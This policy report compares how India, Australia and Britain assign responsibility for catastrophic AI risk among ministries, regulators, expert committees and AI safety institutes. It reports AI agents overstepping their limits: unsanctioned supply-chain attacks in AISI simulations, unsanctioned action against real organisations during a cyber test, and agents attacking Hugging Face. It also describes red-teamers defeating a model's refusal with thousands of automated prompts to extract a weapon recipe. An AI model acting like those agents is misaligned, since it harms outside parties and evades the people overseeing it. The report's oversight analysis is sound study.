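# How governments share responsibility for catastrophic AI risks: regulators, technical committees and AI safety institutes

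## The risks, the public bodies and the difficulty of joining them

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an AI system causes or enables harm on a national scale, such as mass casualties or the failure of essential services. Concern centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which a few companies build and sell for almost any use. Governments divide their work by subject, with a ministry for health, a regulator for banks and an agency for secret intelligence. A danger from a general-purpose product fits none of these divisions. In whole-of-government coordination, ministries, regulators and security agencies act on one risk under agreed roles, though governments disagree a good deal about what those roles should be.

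Nobody knows how large the catastrophic risk from AI is. The World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, sorted the dangers of frontier AI into five groups in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Its experts judged that criminal misuse, false information and failures of critical systems have already done harm, but that the conditions that could set off a catastrophe are still poorly understood. Governments therefore have to prepare for events they have seen only on a small scale.

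### Cyber events, weapons and disobedient agents

The evidence is fullest for cyberattacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises the country on computer security, has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. AI made these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the attackers exploited old weaknesses and gained no ability that ordinary criminals lack. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI had enabled the November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. However, Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, noted that Downing Street would say only that the attack's speed and nature suggested the use of AI. The department still paid pensions and benefits,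 so the attack was not a catastrophe. But the NCSC thinks it highly likely that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028.

Weaponisation is the use of AI to make or use biological, chemical, nuclear or other weapons. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that non-experts were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with an AI model's help than with the internet alone, as Transformer reported in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. A protocol is only an early step towards a weapon, which also requires materials, production and a means of release. But the institute also found that novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, which weakens the assumption that only trained specialists could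 make much progress towards a weapon.

Companies train their models to refuse such requests and add filters on top. These safeguards are getting better. The time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round them rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, according to the British science ministry's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still got round the safeguards of every system they tried.

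The last danger is that an AI agent may take steps nobody asked for, even with no hostile person involved. An agent is a system that uses software tools to plan and carry out a task of many steps with little supervision. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a victim through software it trusts) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. That year, agents in one of the institute's own routine cyber tests also took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Security services mostly watch hostile people and regulators mostly watch firms in one industry, so neither is clearly responsible for an agent that misbehaves in a government-run test.

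### Why one model can endanger many sectors

Hospitals, banks and power companies run much of the same software. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, found thousands of serious flaws in widely used programs. Anthropic says the model can turn an undiscovered flaw into a working attack. Anyone who has such an attack can try it on every organisation that runs the program. Banks and financial regulators were among the first to worry, but the flaws were not specific to banking.

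Failures also spread from one sector to another, since payments, hospitals and telephone networks all need electricity. For this reason, researchers at CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, argued that the Department of Homeland Security should lead American preparations for AI emergencies, because it already coordinates the federal agencies that each look after one sector of critical infrastructure. They added that the department and its partners would need more AI expertise to do this.

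A commentary for RUSI, a defence think tank in London, argued that watching one dangerous model and its maker is not enough, because OpenAI had already introduced a cyber model of its own and China's 360 Digital Security Group had reported progress on another. Open-weight models, whose inner parameters anyone can download and run, spread the capability further. AISI found in July 2026 that the best of them trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from a previous gap of six to ten months. Once a capability is in an open-weight model, a government can no longer ask the developer to withdraw it and can only strengthen the defences of possible victims, who are in every sector.

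### Four tasks, and who holds the means for each

A government facing such a risk has to notice it, assess it, decide what to do and act. Different bodies have the means to do these tasks, and those bodies do not automatically talk to one another.

Noticing a risk starts with the company, because it has the facts. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that early tests of its upcoming Astra model could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the level at which a model can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. A public body could have known this sooner only if OpenAI had chosen to share it. CSET's researchers pointed out that the US government had inside knowledge of earlier technologies because it had helped to fund and develop them, whereas private firms hold the facts about frontier AI. Those firms have reasons to keep quiet, because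 rivals may learn from a disclosed capability and a disclosed accident hurts a firm's reputation.

Fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference examined had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses (events that could have become incidents but did not). The count uses public information up to August 2026, so it would miss a secret arrangement between a company and an intelligence agency. It still suggests that most governments would learn of a near miss by chance or from the press.

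Judging how serious a warning is takes two kinds of knowledge that one organisation rarely has. An AI safety institute has engineers who can test a model on hundreds of tasks to measure what it can do, while a security agency knows who might want to use it to cause harm. The NCSC explained in its 2024 assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, that it combines classified intelligence with industry, academic and open sources. A model that can help make a nerve agent is a more serious problem if a security agency knows of a group seeking one. But the institute's staff may not be cleared to hear about that group, and the agency may not have people who can test the model.

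Ministers and, above them, the head of government make the decisions. They can set priorities between departments, spend money and invoke emergency powers, and they answer to parliament for the result. After the November attack, Burnham ordered an urgent investigation, told the affected department to commission an expert review and asked for a rapid assessment of cyber defences across all departments, IBTimes UK reported. No institute or regulator could have given all of those orders. But ministers usually know the least about the technology and are the last to hear of a problem. Escalation means passing a warning upward until it reaches someone with the authority to act on it, and it can fail at any step.

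Outside a crisis, governments act largely through sectoral regulators, which are public bodies with legal powers over one industry, such as banking, energy or medicines. Depending on the law, a regulator can demand records, carry out inspections, order repairs, impose fines and withdraw licences. Its staff also know the industry's machines and how quickly they can be repaired. A bank may be able to install a software fix overnight, while a power station has to wait for a planned shutdown. However, a regulator's powers apply only within its sector, and few regulators have any power over the company that made the AI model. Some governments also name a lead body in advance to direct the response to a given kind of crisis.

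Governments usually join all these holders through committees, which are of two quite different kinds. A committee of officials consists of people who work for the bodies involved. Its members can commit their own organisations and can often see secret material, but each also has a department's interests to defend. Burnham's new AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair himself, is the ministerial version, and a committee at that level can settle disputes as well as record them. A committee of outside experts draws on universities, laboratories and industry. Its members can give unwelcome opinions without risking a career in government, but they cannot give orders, so their influence depends on whether an official must respond. The European Union's scientific panel of AI experts has a formal route to officials through the "qualified alert", which it can send to the European Commission's AI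 Office. Either kind can be a standing technical committee, a permanent group that assesses AI risks and advises or alerts those who can act.

### The AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Officials wanted to check for themselves what companies told them about their models. In remarks published by DSIT, Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, later described the purpose as building scientific capability inside government to understand the systems as they evolve, "not after the fact".

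The institutes grew quickly. By February 2024, according to its own record, the British institute had hired from DeepMind and Oxford and begun testing models before their release. In April it agreed to test models jointly with the American institute, and by the end of the year the two had examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before launch. Canada and Australia also set up institutes. The names have since changed with the politics. In 2025 Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security", and the American institute, part of the Commerce Department, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" has been the American government's official label for AI since September.

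Most institutes have no power to regulate, and they need the developer's consent to test closed models. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". A willing company can provide a model before launch, switch off its safeguards and have engineers explain it, but it also has a say in what the institute sees and when. Institutes don't need consent to test open-weight models, because anyone can download them. That allowed AISI to compare the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed rivals in 2026. However, by the time an institute can test a model this way, anyone can also misuse it.

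The British government also keeps the institute's findings separate from decisions. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a survey of its two years of testing, provides evidence for decision-makers but, by design, makes no policy recommendations. This protects the institute's standing with companies and ministers, but leaves open who must act when the evidence is alarming.

### How fast the ground moves

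AISI tracks a model's cyber capability by its "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes in 80 per cent of attempts. Task length is measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimated doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026. The horizon would grow almost threefold in a year at the earlier rate and nearly sixfold at the later one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

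These figures are rough. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the tasks are self-contained puzzles, not defended networks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a private firm, found a similar pace in its own tests, with a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024.

The larger error is probably that the tests understate what models can do. AISI had limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text in which a model reads and writes. *More compute, more capability*, which the institute published in the summer of 2026, showed that with 50 million tokens the trend for models of the past year was about 60 per cent steeper, and the time horizon of the best models rose from roughly two hours to fourteen. A testing body that cannot afford long runs may therefore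 stop a test too soon and wrongly tell its minister that the model is harmless.

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of a harder trial. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted vulnerabilities, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, one of which took just over five hours and cost about $50. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) records that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

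AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) explains that the network was small and had no human defenders, and that a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, therefore warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, and he expected open-weight models of similar ability during 2027. He told organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days, and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

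The NCSC can only advise, however. Haigh estimates that water companies and hospitals have months to do what he asked, but whether they do it depends on their managers, their regulators and, if necessary, a minister.

### Four views and the questions between them

One view is that existing regulators should keep their powers and coordinate through a standing committee, because they know their industries and can already give orders. A second is that one technical institute should serve the whole government, because few ministries could hire their own staff to test a frontier model. A third is that security agencies and the head of government should lead, because the most serious cases depend on secret intelligence and need quick orders. The last is that the law should set duties and powers in advance, so that a warning does not depend on a company's goodwill or a minister's attention.

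Much of each view is compatible with the others. They divide on four questions:

- Can sectoral regulators cope with a threat that reaches every sector at once?
- Who should test models for weapons risks, a civilian institute or bodies that work with classified material?
- What must companies report, to whom and how fast?
- Who may act on a warning, and what may they order?

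## First view: existing regulators keep their powers and a standing committee joins them

India is the clearest example of this view. In *India AI Governance Guidelines*, Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) proposed that the country regulate uses of AI sector by sector rather than the underlying technology. Existing regulators would keep their powers, a small permanent group would coordinate them, and Parliament would not need to pass a separate AI law for now. They wrote the guidelines as a committee for the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), and the government released them in November 2025.

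### The case for leaving powers where they are

The argument for this view is that harm from AI appears in sectors that already have regulators. A model can affect a bank only when someone uses it inside the bank or against it, and the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, already has legal powers, inspectors and contacts among the bank's managers. A new AI regulator would have to learn banking, then telecoms, then medicine, and would probably spend its first years arguing with the existing regulators about who was in charge. Parliament would also have to create it first, while the banking laws already apply.

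People who know a sector can also spot gaps that a generalist would miss. India bans the use of prenatal tests to select a child's sex. Ravindran and colleagues pointed out that an AI model that reads radiology images could reveal the sex of a foetus, and they asked the government to review the law with such models in mind. They also accepted that direct human supervision does not work when algorithms trade at high speed. A general AI regulator might well have required a person to approve every trade. Ravindran and colleagues instead suggested safeguards such as circuit breakers, which stop the activity automatically and which securities regulators have long experience of using.

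A ministry official said in Hindustan Times' *As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach* that strict guidance from MeitY affects every industry at once. A financial regulator, by contrast, can be strict with banks and exchanges, which are critical infrastructure, without burdening a company that makes a homework app.

Regulators can also use the firms that buy AI models to put pressure on the companies that make them. In draft guidelines of 30 October 2026, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) proposed to hold phone companies directly accountable for whatever goes wrong with the AI in their networks, including AI bought from vendors, and to make them report serious failures to TRAI. That would give phone companies a strong reason to demand tests and guarantees before they buy. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) has used the same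 method with investment advisers. According to NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute*, advisers must tell clients how far they rely on AI, and they remain responsible for the investment decision.

All of this depends on a regulated company using the model. Sectoral regulators have no authority over a criminal who downloads an open-weight model, or over a foreign developer whose agents break out of a test. They can still do a great deal against cyberattacks, because they can order the likely victims to strengthen their defences. But they have no similar list of firms to instruct when someone has a protocol for making a virus.

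Ravindran and colleagues were mostly thinking of other harms, such as deepfakes, discrimination and misuse of personal data. They wanted India's risk framework to rest on empirical evidence of harm and advised regulators to give priority to "real and present harm" or a threat to life, livelihood or well-being. This approach is sensible for fraud, which leaves victims and records. It helps much less with a catastrophe that has not happened yet, because the only evidence may be a laboratory test and somebody's judgement of what the result means.

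### The design on paper

The committee divided the work among four kinds of body:

- The AI Governance Group would decide overall policy. It would coordinate ministries and regulators, study emerging risks and look for gaps in the law.
- The Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) would advise the group. Its members would have experience in fields such as machine learning, law, public administration and national security.
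- The AI Safety Institute would test AI systems, do research, draft standards and train officials.
- The sectoral regulators would watch for harm in their own industries, issue rules and enforce them.

MeitY would be the lead ministry for AI, responsible for both its adoption and its regulation. The institute and CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team, would give it technical help. Of the four bodies, only the regulators could penalise a company, and they would not have to act on the institute's warnings.

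MeitY had published a simpler draft in January 2025, which proposed an inter-ministerial committee with a technical secretariat. It drew more than 2,500 submissions from the public, industry and government bodies. The final text kept the committee under a new name and in effect split the secretariat's work between TPEC, which advises, and the institute, which does testing and research.

The split brings in people from outside government but makes it harder to follow up on warnings. A secretariat has permanent staff who can chase a ministry that does not reply, while the members of an expert committee have other jobs and meet only when called. The final text gives the institute a secretariat for research, drafting and training, but nobody in the secretariat is responsible for following a warning until someone acts.

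### National security, loss of control and the incident database

Ravindran and colleagues sorted AI risks into six categories, including threats to national security and loss of control over AI systems. Under national security, they listed disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and lethal autonomous weapons. They did not list biological or chemical weapons, although Britain's institute was already testing whether models could help with dangerous biology.

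They proposed that the Ministry of Home Affairs sit on the group and that TPEC include people with a background in national security or law enforcement. Law enforcement agencies could also work with the institute and TPEC to turn incident reports into risk frameworks for telecom networks, energy grids and nuclear plants.

However, the committee's table of institutions includes no regulator for electricity or nuclear power, where a failure could be far deadlier than one at a stockbroker. The regulators and similar bodies in the table cover banking, securities, insurance, telecoms, medical research and health services. The table is only illustrative, so a later version could add the missing regulators. The table also omits the National Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Centre, which PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary from the government's press office, describes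 as the main body for protecting critical computer systems across strategic sectors.

The committee recommended human checks at critical decision points to guard against loss of control, so that someone can review or override an AI system before it does harm. It also recommended regular tests, audit trails and reporting protocols for critical sectors, and foresaw agents that coordinate through covert protocols. But the safeguards it recommended are mainly for organisations that use AI in their own operations. They would not have applied to the OpenAI agents that attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026) reported that Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the government's IndiaAI Mission, cited that attack as a reason for guardrails.

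Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and IT, has since asked for a way to stop AI that goes out of control. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, an AI specialist at the testing company AiEnsured, explained in NDTV's *AI Consultation Paper* (2026) that this would require an operator to block new tool calls, revoke the agent's access and cancel its pending jobs. Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done, so recovery procedures are also needed, and someone has to test the controls while the agent is in the middle of a task. A sectoral regulator could require all of this from a bank, but not easily from a model developer abroad.

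The incident database is the part of the design most like a warning system. Regulators could run their own databases in a common format, and a national system would collect data from them. Ravindran and colleagues wanted organisations to report confidentially and without the threat of penalties. They also wanted the database to hold classified intelligence on AI-enabled cyberattacks, disinformation and hybrid threats. But they did not name a body to run it or give a launch date more specific than the "medium term". In autumn 2026 Sagar Vishnoi, an AI adviser speaking to NDTV, was still calling for an incident-reporting mechanism.

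It is also unclear what people should report. The main text uses an OECD definition, under which an AI incident leads to a specific harm. The glossary's definition is broader and includes unpredictable behaviour that could cause harm, so a near miss would count. A test showing that a new model can break into a simulated power company probably fits neither definition, because nobody was harmed and the model did what the tester asked. Such a finding would have to reach the people who run real power companies some other way.

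### What the government set up in April 2026

MeitY created the group on 13 April 2026 and added the economy to its name. Under MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), the minister for electronics and IT is the chair and his junior minister, Jitin Prasada, is the vice-chair. The other eight members are:

- the government's principal scientific adviser and its chief economic adviser;
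- the chief executive of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank;
- a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat;
- the top civil servants for telecommunications, economic affairs, science and technology, and electronics and IT.

Ravindran and colleagues had wanted the principal scientific adviser to chair the group. Vaishnaw, who chairs it instead, has more authority over other departments because he is a minister, and he also runs the railways and the information and broadcasting ministry. However, he leads the ministry whose job is to promote AI, so he will have reason to hope the testers are wrong if an alarming result threatens a popular product.

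The expert committee has the same problem. MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026), which bears the same date, makes the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, the chair. He also convenes AIGEG. The other members are Ravindran, Rajat Moona of IIT Gandhinagar and representatives of three industry bodies: Nasscom, the Data Security Council of India and the Manufacturers' Association for Information Technology. Industry holds half of the six seats. The Guidelines had suggested including a national security expert, but the order reserves no seat for one, nor for the AI Safety Institute.

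News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026) describes the Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) as an advisory body that will help AIGEG make well-informed decisions. Under its founding order, TPEC briefs AIGEG, identifies risks and regulatory gaps, and follows new AI capabilities. The order does not specify how often TPEC must do these things.

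The national security secretariat has a seat in the group, as IAPP's *Notes from the Asia Pacific region* also records. This gives the group a member who can consider technical warnings alongside secret intelligence. Ravindran and colleagues had not proposed including the secretariat. They had proposed the ministries of home affairs and external affairs, but neither has a seat. No regulator has one either, although the Guidelines had suggested TRAI, the competition and data protection authorities, and sectoral bodies such as the RBI and SEBI.

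The absence of regulators is a serious objection to the arrangement, because this view depends on what regulators know and can do. A group that coordinates regulators but has none as members will learn late that a bank cannot install a software fix before the weekend, or that a rule it is considering already exists. MeitY's order gave no reason for leaving regulators out. Neither did its public statement, as Business Standard's *Govt forms high-level inter-ministerial body to steer AI governance plan* reported it, which described the members as senior people from policy, science, security and economic affairs.

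The government could have invited regulators when their sector was on the agenda, but the founding order contains no such rule. Inviting them this way would have met three reasonable concerns about making them members. Ravindran and colleagues asked for a small group but suggested at least fourteen institutions for it, and committees that large tend to be ineffective. The civil servants for economic affairs and telecommunications can already speak for the ministries closest to the RBI and TRAI. A regulator may also prefer to keep its distance from a committee under a minister, since its independence is part of its value.

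Six of the group's nine tasks come almost word for word from the Guidelines, including coordinating policy across regulators and studying emerging risks. The other three are economic: drawing up a ten-year plan for the use of AI, sorting possible uses into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer", and preparing for the effects on jobs. These three follow the government's Economic Survey, which had recommended a body that could match the spread of AI to the labour market. They are important in a country with so many informal workers, but they will leave the group's ten busy members less time for catastrophic risks. The order gives the group no role in an emergency.

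Most of what is known about the group's work comes from unnamed officials. Business Standard's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight* reports that the group planned early on to concentrate funding on a few uses of AI that could show results within 12 to 18 months, with health care, agriculture and education as priorities. Business Standard's *Rethink on safe harbour rules for AI models and tools* reports that AIGEG and TPEC were both discussing a legal framework for AI, including the liability of companies that develop frontier models. After reports that models like Anthropic's Mythos could find flaws in old banking software, both bodies suggested that regulation begin with high-impact sectors such as finance and public services, although no financial regulator is a member of the group.

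### An institute that is still taking shape

The design relies on the AI Safety Institute for its technical judgement, but it is unclear whether the institute exists. In November 2025 Ravindran and colleagues called it "recently established", and Krishnan wrote in the foreword that it had already been set up by the IndiaAI Mission, the government programme that pays for computing power, data and Indian models. Eleven months later Shrivastava, a senior official of the Mission, referred to the institute's formal constitution as still to come. In November 2026 officials told NDTV that the government was considering an AI safety institute.

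Most likely, research projects are running under the Mission's safety programme, but the institute itself is not yet a working organisation. Mint's *AI governance* (2026), a review of the Guidelines' first year by a fellow of the Observer Research Foundation, supports this. The reviewer wrote that efforts to make the institute operational were under way, and counted 13 projects on subjects including bias, explainability and deepfake detection. This research is useful, but a minister could not use it to find out whether a new model can attack a power grid.

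Ayush reports that Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, told the conference where Shrivastava spoke that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark (a standard set of tests for comparing models). India could borrow foreign benchmarks for cyber capabilities, which are much the same everywhere, but it would still need enough computing power for long test runs. When the Guidelines came out, the Mission was building a secure cluster of 3,000 advanced chips for "sovereign and strategic" uses. Ravindran and colleagues asked for computing power for safety tests in general but did not propose reserving any of this cluster for the institute.

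AIGEG and TPEC have both asked the government to set up the institute faster. An official told Business Standard that the reason was access to restricted models such as Mythos and OpenAI's latest. Another official thought a government-controlled institute would be better placed to work out the details of that access. This is a good argument for the institute, because a developer that limits a dangerous model to a few trusted users will want a competent public body to deal with. It also shows how much India depends on foreign companies, since the institute's first task would be to persuade Anthropic or OpenAI to share a model.

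### The path of a warning

Suppose the institute is operating and finds that a new model can break into software used by most Indian banks. The table shows what would happen to that finding under the Guidelines and the two orders of April 2026.

| Step | Task in the documents | Missing duty or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The institute obtains the model | Test and evaluate AI systems | No developer has to provide a model, before launch or after |
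| The institute decides that the result is serious | Assess risks | No threshold at which a finding becomes a warning |
| The institute tells TPEC | Support TPEC and the group with risk assessments | No deadline and no set form; the institute has no seat |
| TPEC briefs AIGEG | Brief the group on "matters of national importance" | No deadline and no test of what is important enough |
| AIGEG contacts the RBI | Coordinate policy across ministries and regulators | No duty to meet or reply, and no stated power to give the RBI an order |
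| The RBI acts | Monitor harm, issue guidance and enforce the law in finance | No duty to answer a warning; the RBI decides under its own law |

Only the last row contains real powers. Once the RBI is convinced, it can move quickly and banks will obey. Every earlier step depends on goodwill, and the finding passes through two committees before it reaches the RBI. If banks have only hours to fix a serious flaw, even a committee that meets every month could be far too slow.

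In practice, officials would probably not wait for the committees. Under the Guidelines, the institute is also meant to coordinate with regulators on safety issues, so its director could call the RBI directly. Krishnan chairs TPEC and convenes AIGEG, so he could pass a warning from the first to the second in an afternoon. For cyber threats, India can also use CERT-In, which predates the new bodies and already sends out threat advisories in real time.

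But a shortcut depends on the right people knowing each other and being available. If Krishnan is away, or doubts the finding, nobody else has a duty to pass it on. The shortcut through CERT-In also works only for computer security. If the institute found that a model could guide a novice through making a virus, its staff would find nothing in the documents about which regulator to call. The medical research council and the health ministry are both plausible, and each might reasonably assume that the other was dealing with it.

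The government could repair most of the path with another office memorandum that set a threshold, named a contact in each regulator and required a written reply within a day or two, so none of this is an argument against existing regulators as such. But the government could not use a memorandum to make a foreign developer hand over a model.

### Australia's more direct route

Australia takes the same basic view but applies it differently. In November 2025, Ravindran and colleagues reported that the Australian government was still considering mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI and for general-purpose models. The government's National AI Plan, published the following month, instead relies mainly on existing laws and regulators, with an AI safety institute advising ministers and those regulators.

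The attraction is that findings can go straight from the testers to the people who can act on them, without passing through an expert committee and an inter-ministerial group. A regulator can also ask the testers what they found and how sure they are, which is difficult when it gets a summary from a committee.

A coordinating group has an advantage over this arrangement when one flaw affects several sectors, because regulators who receive the same advice separately may disagree about how urgent the flaw is. Somebody also has to decide which sector gets scarce engineers first. In Australia that would fall to ministers, who would need to hear of the problem in time. And an Australian regulator that receives the institute's advice is as free to ignore it as an Indian one, unless its own law requires it to act.

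### What the regulators did, and the turn towards a law

India's regulators have been more active than its new committees. According to Mint, SEBI extended its rules on algorithmic trading by retail investors to all stockbrokers in April 2026. In June, the RBI published draft guidelines on model risk and the insurance regulator set up a group to study AI. CERT-In issued a blueprint against AI-assisted cyber threats in May and guidelines for auditing the security of AI systems in November. The reviewer did not credit any of these measures to AIGEG, and cautioned that they vary in scope and enforceability.

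This record supports one half of the argument for existing regulators, that they can act within months under laws they already have. But most of these measures deal with AI that regulated firms use themselves. For dangers that crossed several sectors, India mostly turned to a body or a rule that also applied across sectors. The blueprint, which is about attackers who use AI, came from CERT-In, a national body that works across sectors. In February, MeitY amended the general rules for the internet to act against deepfakes.

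On 8 October 2026 Vaishnaw, the chair of AIGEG, said it was time to regulate AI and promised a consultation paper (Business Today, *‘Time has come’: Ashwini Vaishnaw says AI must be regulated*, 2026). Hindustan Times called this a shift, because the government had previously argued that existing laws and voluntary norms were enough. Critics had complained that that earlier approach left gaps on autonomous agents and accountability for harm.

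One of those gaps concerns the companies that make the models. Officials generally treat them as internet "intermediaries", a legal category that also includes search engines and cyber cafés. An intermediary can escape liability for what other people publish through its service, but this exemption makes little sense for a company whose model writes the content itself. Ravindran and colleagues had already doubted that the exemption covers such systems and asked for a clearer law. N.S. Nappinai, a Supreme Court lawyer, told NDTV that the intermediary rules could only be a stopgap, and that regulation must reach anyone who uses AI. Kazim Rizvi, who runs the policy think tank The Dialogue, disagreed. He thought India was right to take its time over a standalone law, because regulators were meanwhile responding to the risks they could see and learning what further rules they needed.

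The government seems to want some of both approaches. In November officials still planned to use existing laws where possible and add new provisions where necessary. But NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* cites sources who said the government was also considering separate safety requirements for the most powerful models. Those would apply to the technology itself, which the Guidelines had proposed not to regulate, and it is hard to see the RBI or TRAI enforcing them. Late that month officials were still vetting the consultation paper, which Vaishnaw had promised within a month. Hindustan Times expects the paper to seek views on who should regulate AI.

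## Second view: a technical institute should serve the whole of government

Britain began with much the same approach as India. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, describes how the government had decided by 2022 to govern AI where people use it, and had told existing regulators to do so with a light touch. ChatGPT's release late that year strengthened doubts that this was enough. The government then set up an institute to study the most advanced models, but it left the regulators' powers unchanged and chose not to regulate the companies that develop those models.

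Supporters of this view argue that the state lacks expertise more than powers, so it should gather its few experts in one institute that every ministry, regulator and security agency can call on.

### Why gather the experts in one place

The simplest reason for sharing one institute is pay. Below its senior leaders, AISI pays at most £145,000 a year, according to a New York Times report that The Indian Express republished. Many of its staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies, and some call their time there a "tour of duty". A government can persuade perhaps a hundred people to do this, but it could hardly do so for every ministry. If it divided the hundred among twelve ministries, each would have eight or nine, too few to build simulated networks, attack a model's safeguards and test its knowledge of chemistry. The twelve teams would also repeat one another's work,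 since they would all be testing the same few models.

Secrecy is another reason to have a single institute. The British government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. A tester checking whether a model gives useful help with a nerve agent has to know what such help would look like, and that knowledge is safer when fewer offices hold it. Developers also take a risk each time they share an unreleased model with the safeguards off, so they will probably deal more readily with one secure office than with twelve.

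However, relying on a single testing body means that any mistake it makes reaches every ministry. AISI's early limit on the length of its cyber tests made models look weaker than they were, and a second team that worked differently might have noticed sooner.

Ministries also need their own staff who can ask the institute useful questions and understand the answers. Peter Wallich, formerly a senior adviser on AI risk at AISI, said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that training he developed there with a colleague had reached more than 400 civil servants. Such a course can teach officials when to consult the institute, but not how to check its work.

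### What the British institute has

By spring 2026, AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models and had over 100 technical staff, according to the annual report of DSIT, the science ministry. It also had access agreements with the major developers. A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint put its annual budget at about £66 million. The American institute gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth as much, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The British government promised AISI a further £120 million in the October 2026 Budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

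AISI's staff come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and hiring them took some changes to civil service practice. Wallich told GovInsider that standard panel interviews and name-blind recruitment, which hides applicants' names to reduce bias, can make it harder to spot people with rare technical skills. AISI piloted a quicker procedure for specialists that still included interviews and oversight.

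The New York Times report describes how the institute's red team simulates attacks on models. Four experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon, and it refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and eventually it gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team gives its test results to the company that made the model.

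Judging whether a recipe like that would work takes people who know about weapons, and AISI has built several links to them. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it announced a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. Adam Beaumont, the interim director in spring 2026, had been a top AI officer at GCHQ. The institute has also published joint advice with GCHQ's NCSC for people who defend networks.

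Some critics disliked this turn. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* took the partnership as a sign that the government was moving towards using frontier AI in defence, and warned that these systems have security weaknesses of their own. A body that helps the armed forces adopt AI does have a reason to play down the technology's faults, but an institute that kept away from defence scientists would know much less about weapons.

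Security clearance causes a more practical problem. Wallich said the process is long and can keep experts who haven't lived in Britain for long from sharing what they know in classified settings. Much of the talent in this field is foreign, so the person who understands a model best may be unable to attend the meeting where officials discuss what an enemy could do with it.

### How a finding reaches the rest of government

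AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in writing in April 2026 that AISI's role was to build an evidence base on the risks and inform government decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He also said that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, and that the government had committed to strengthening the regulators' capabilities. So Britain has kept the first view for ordinary uses of AI and added an institute for the most capable models.

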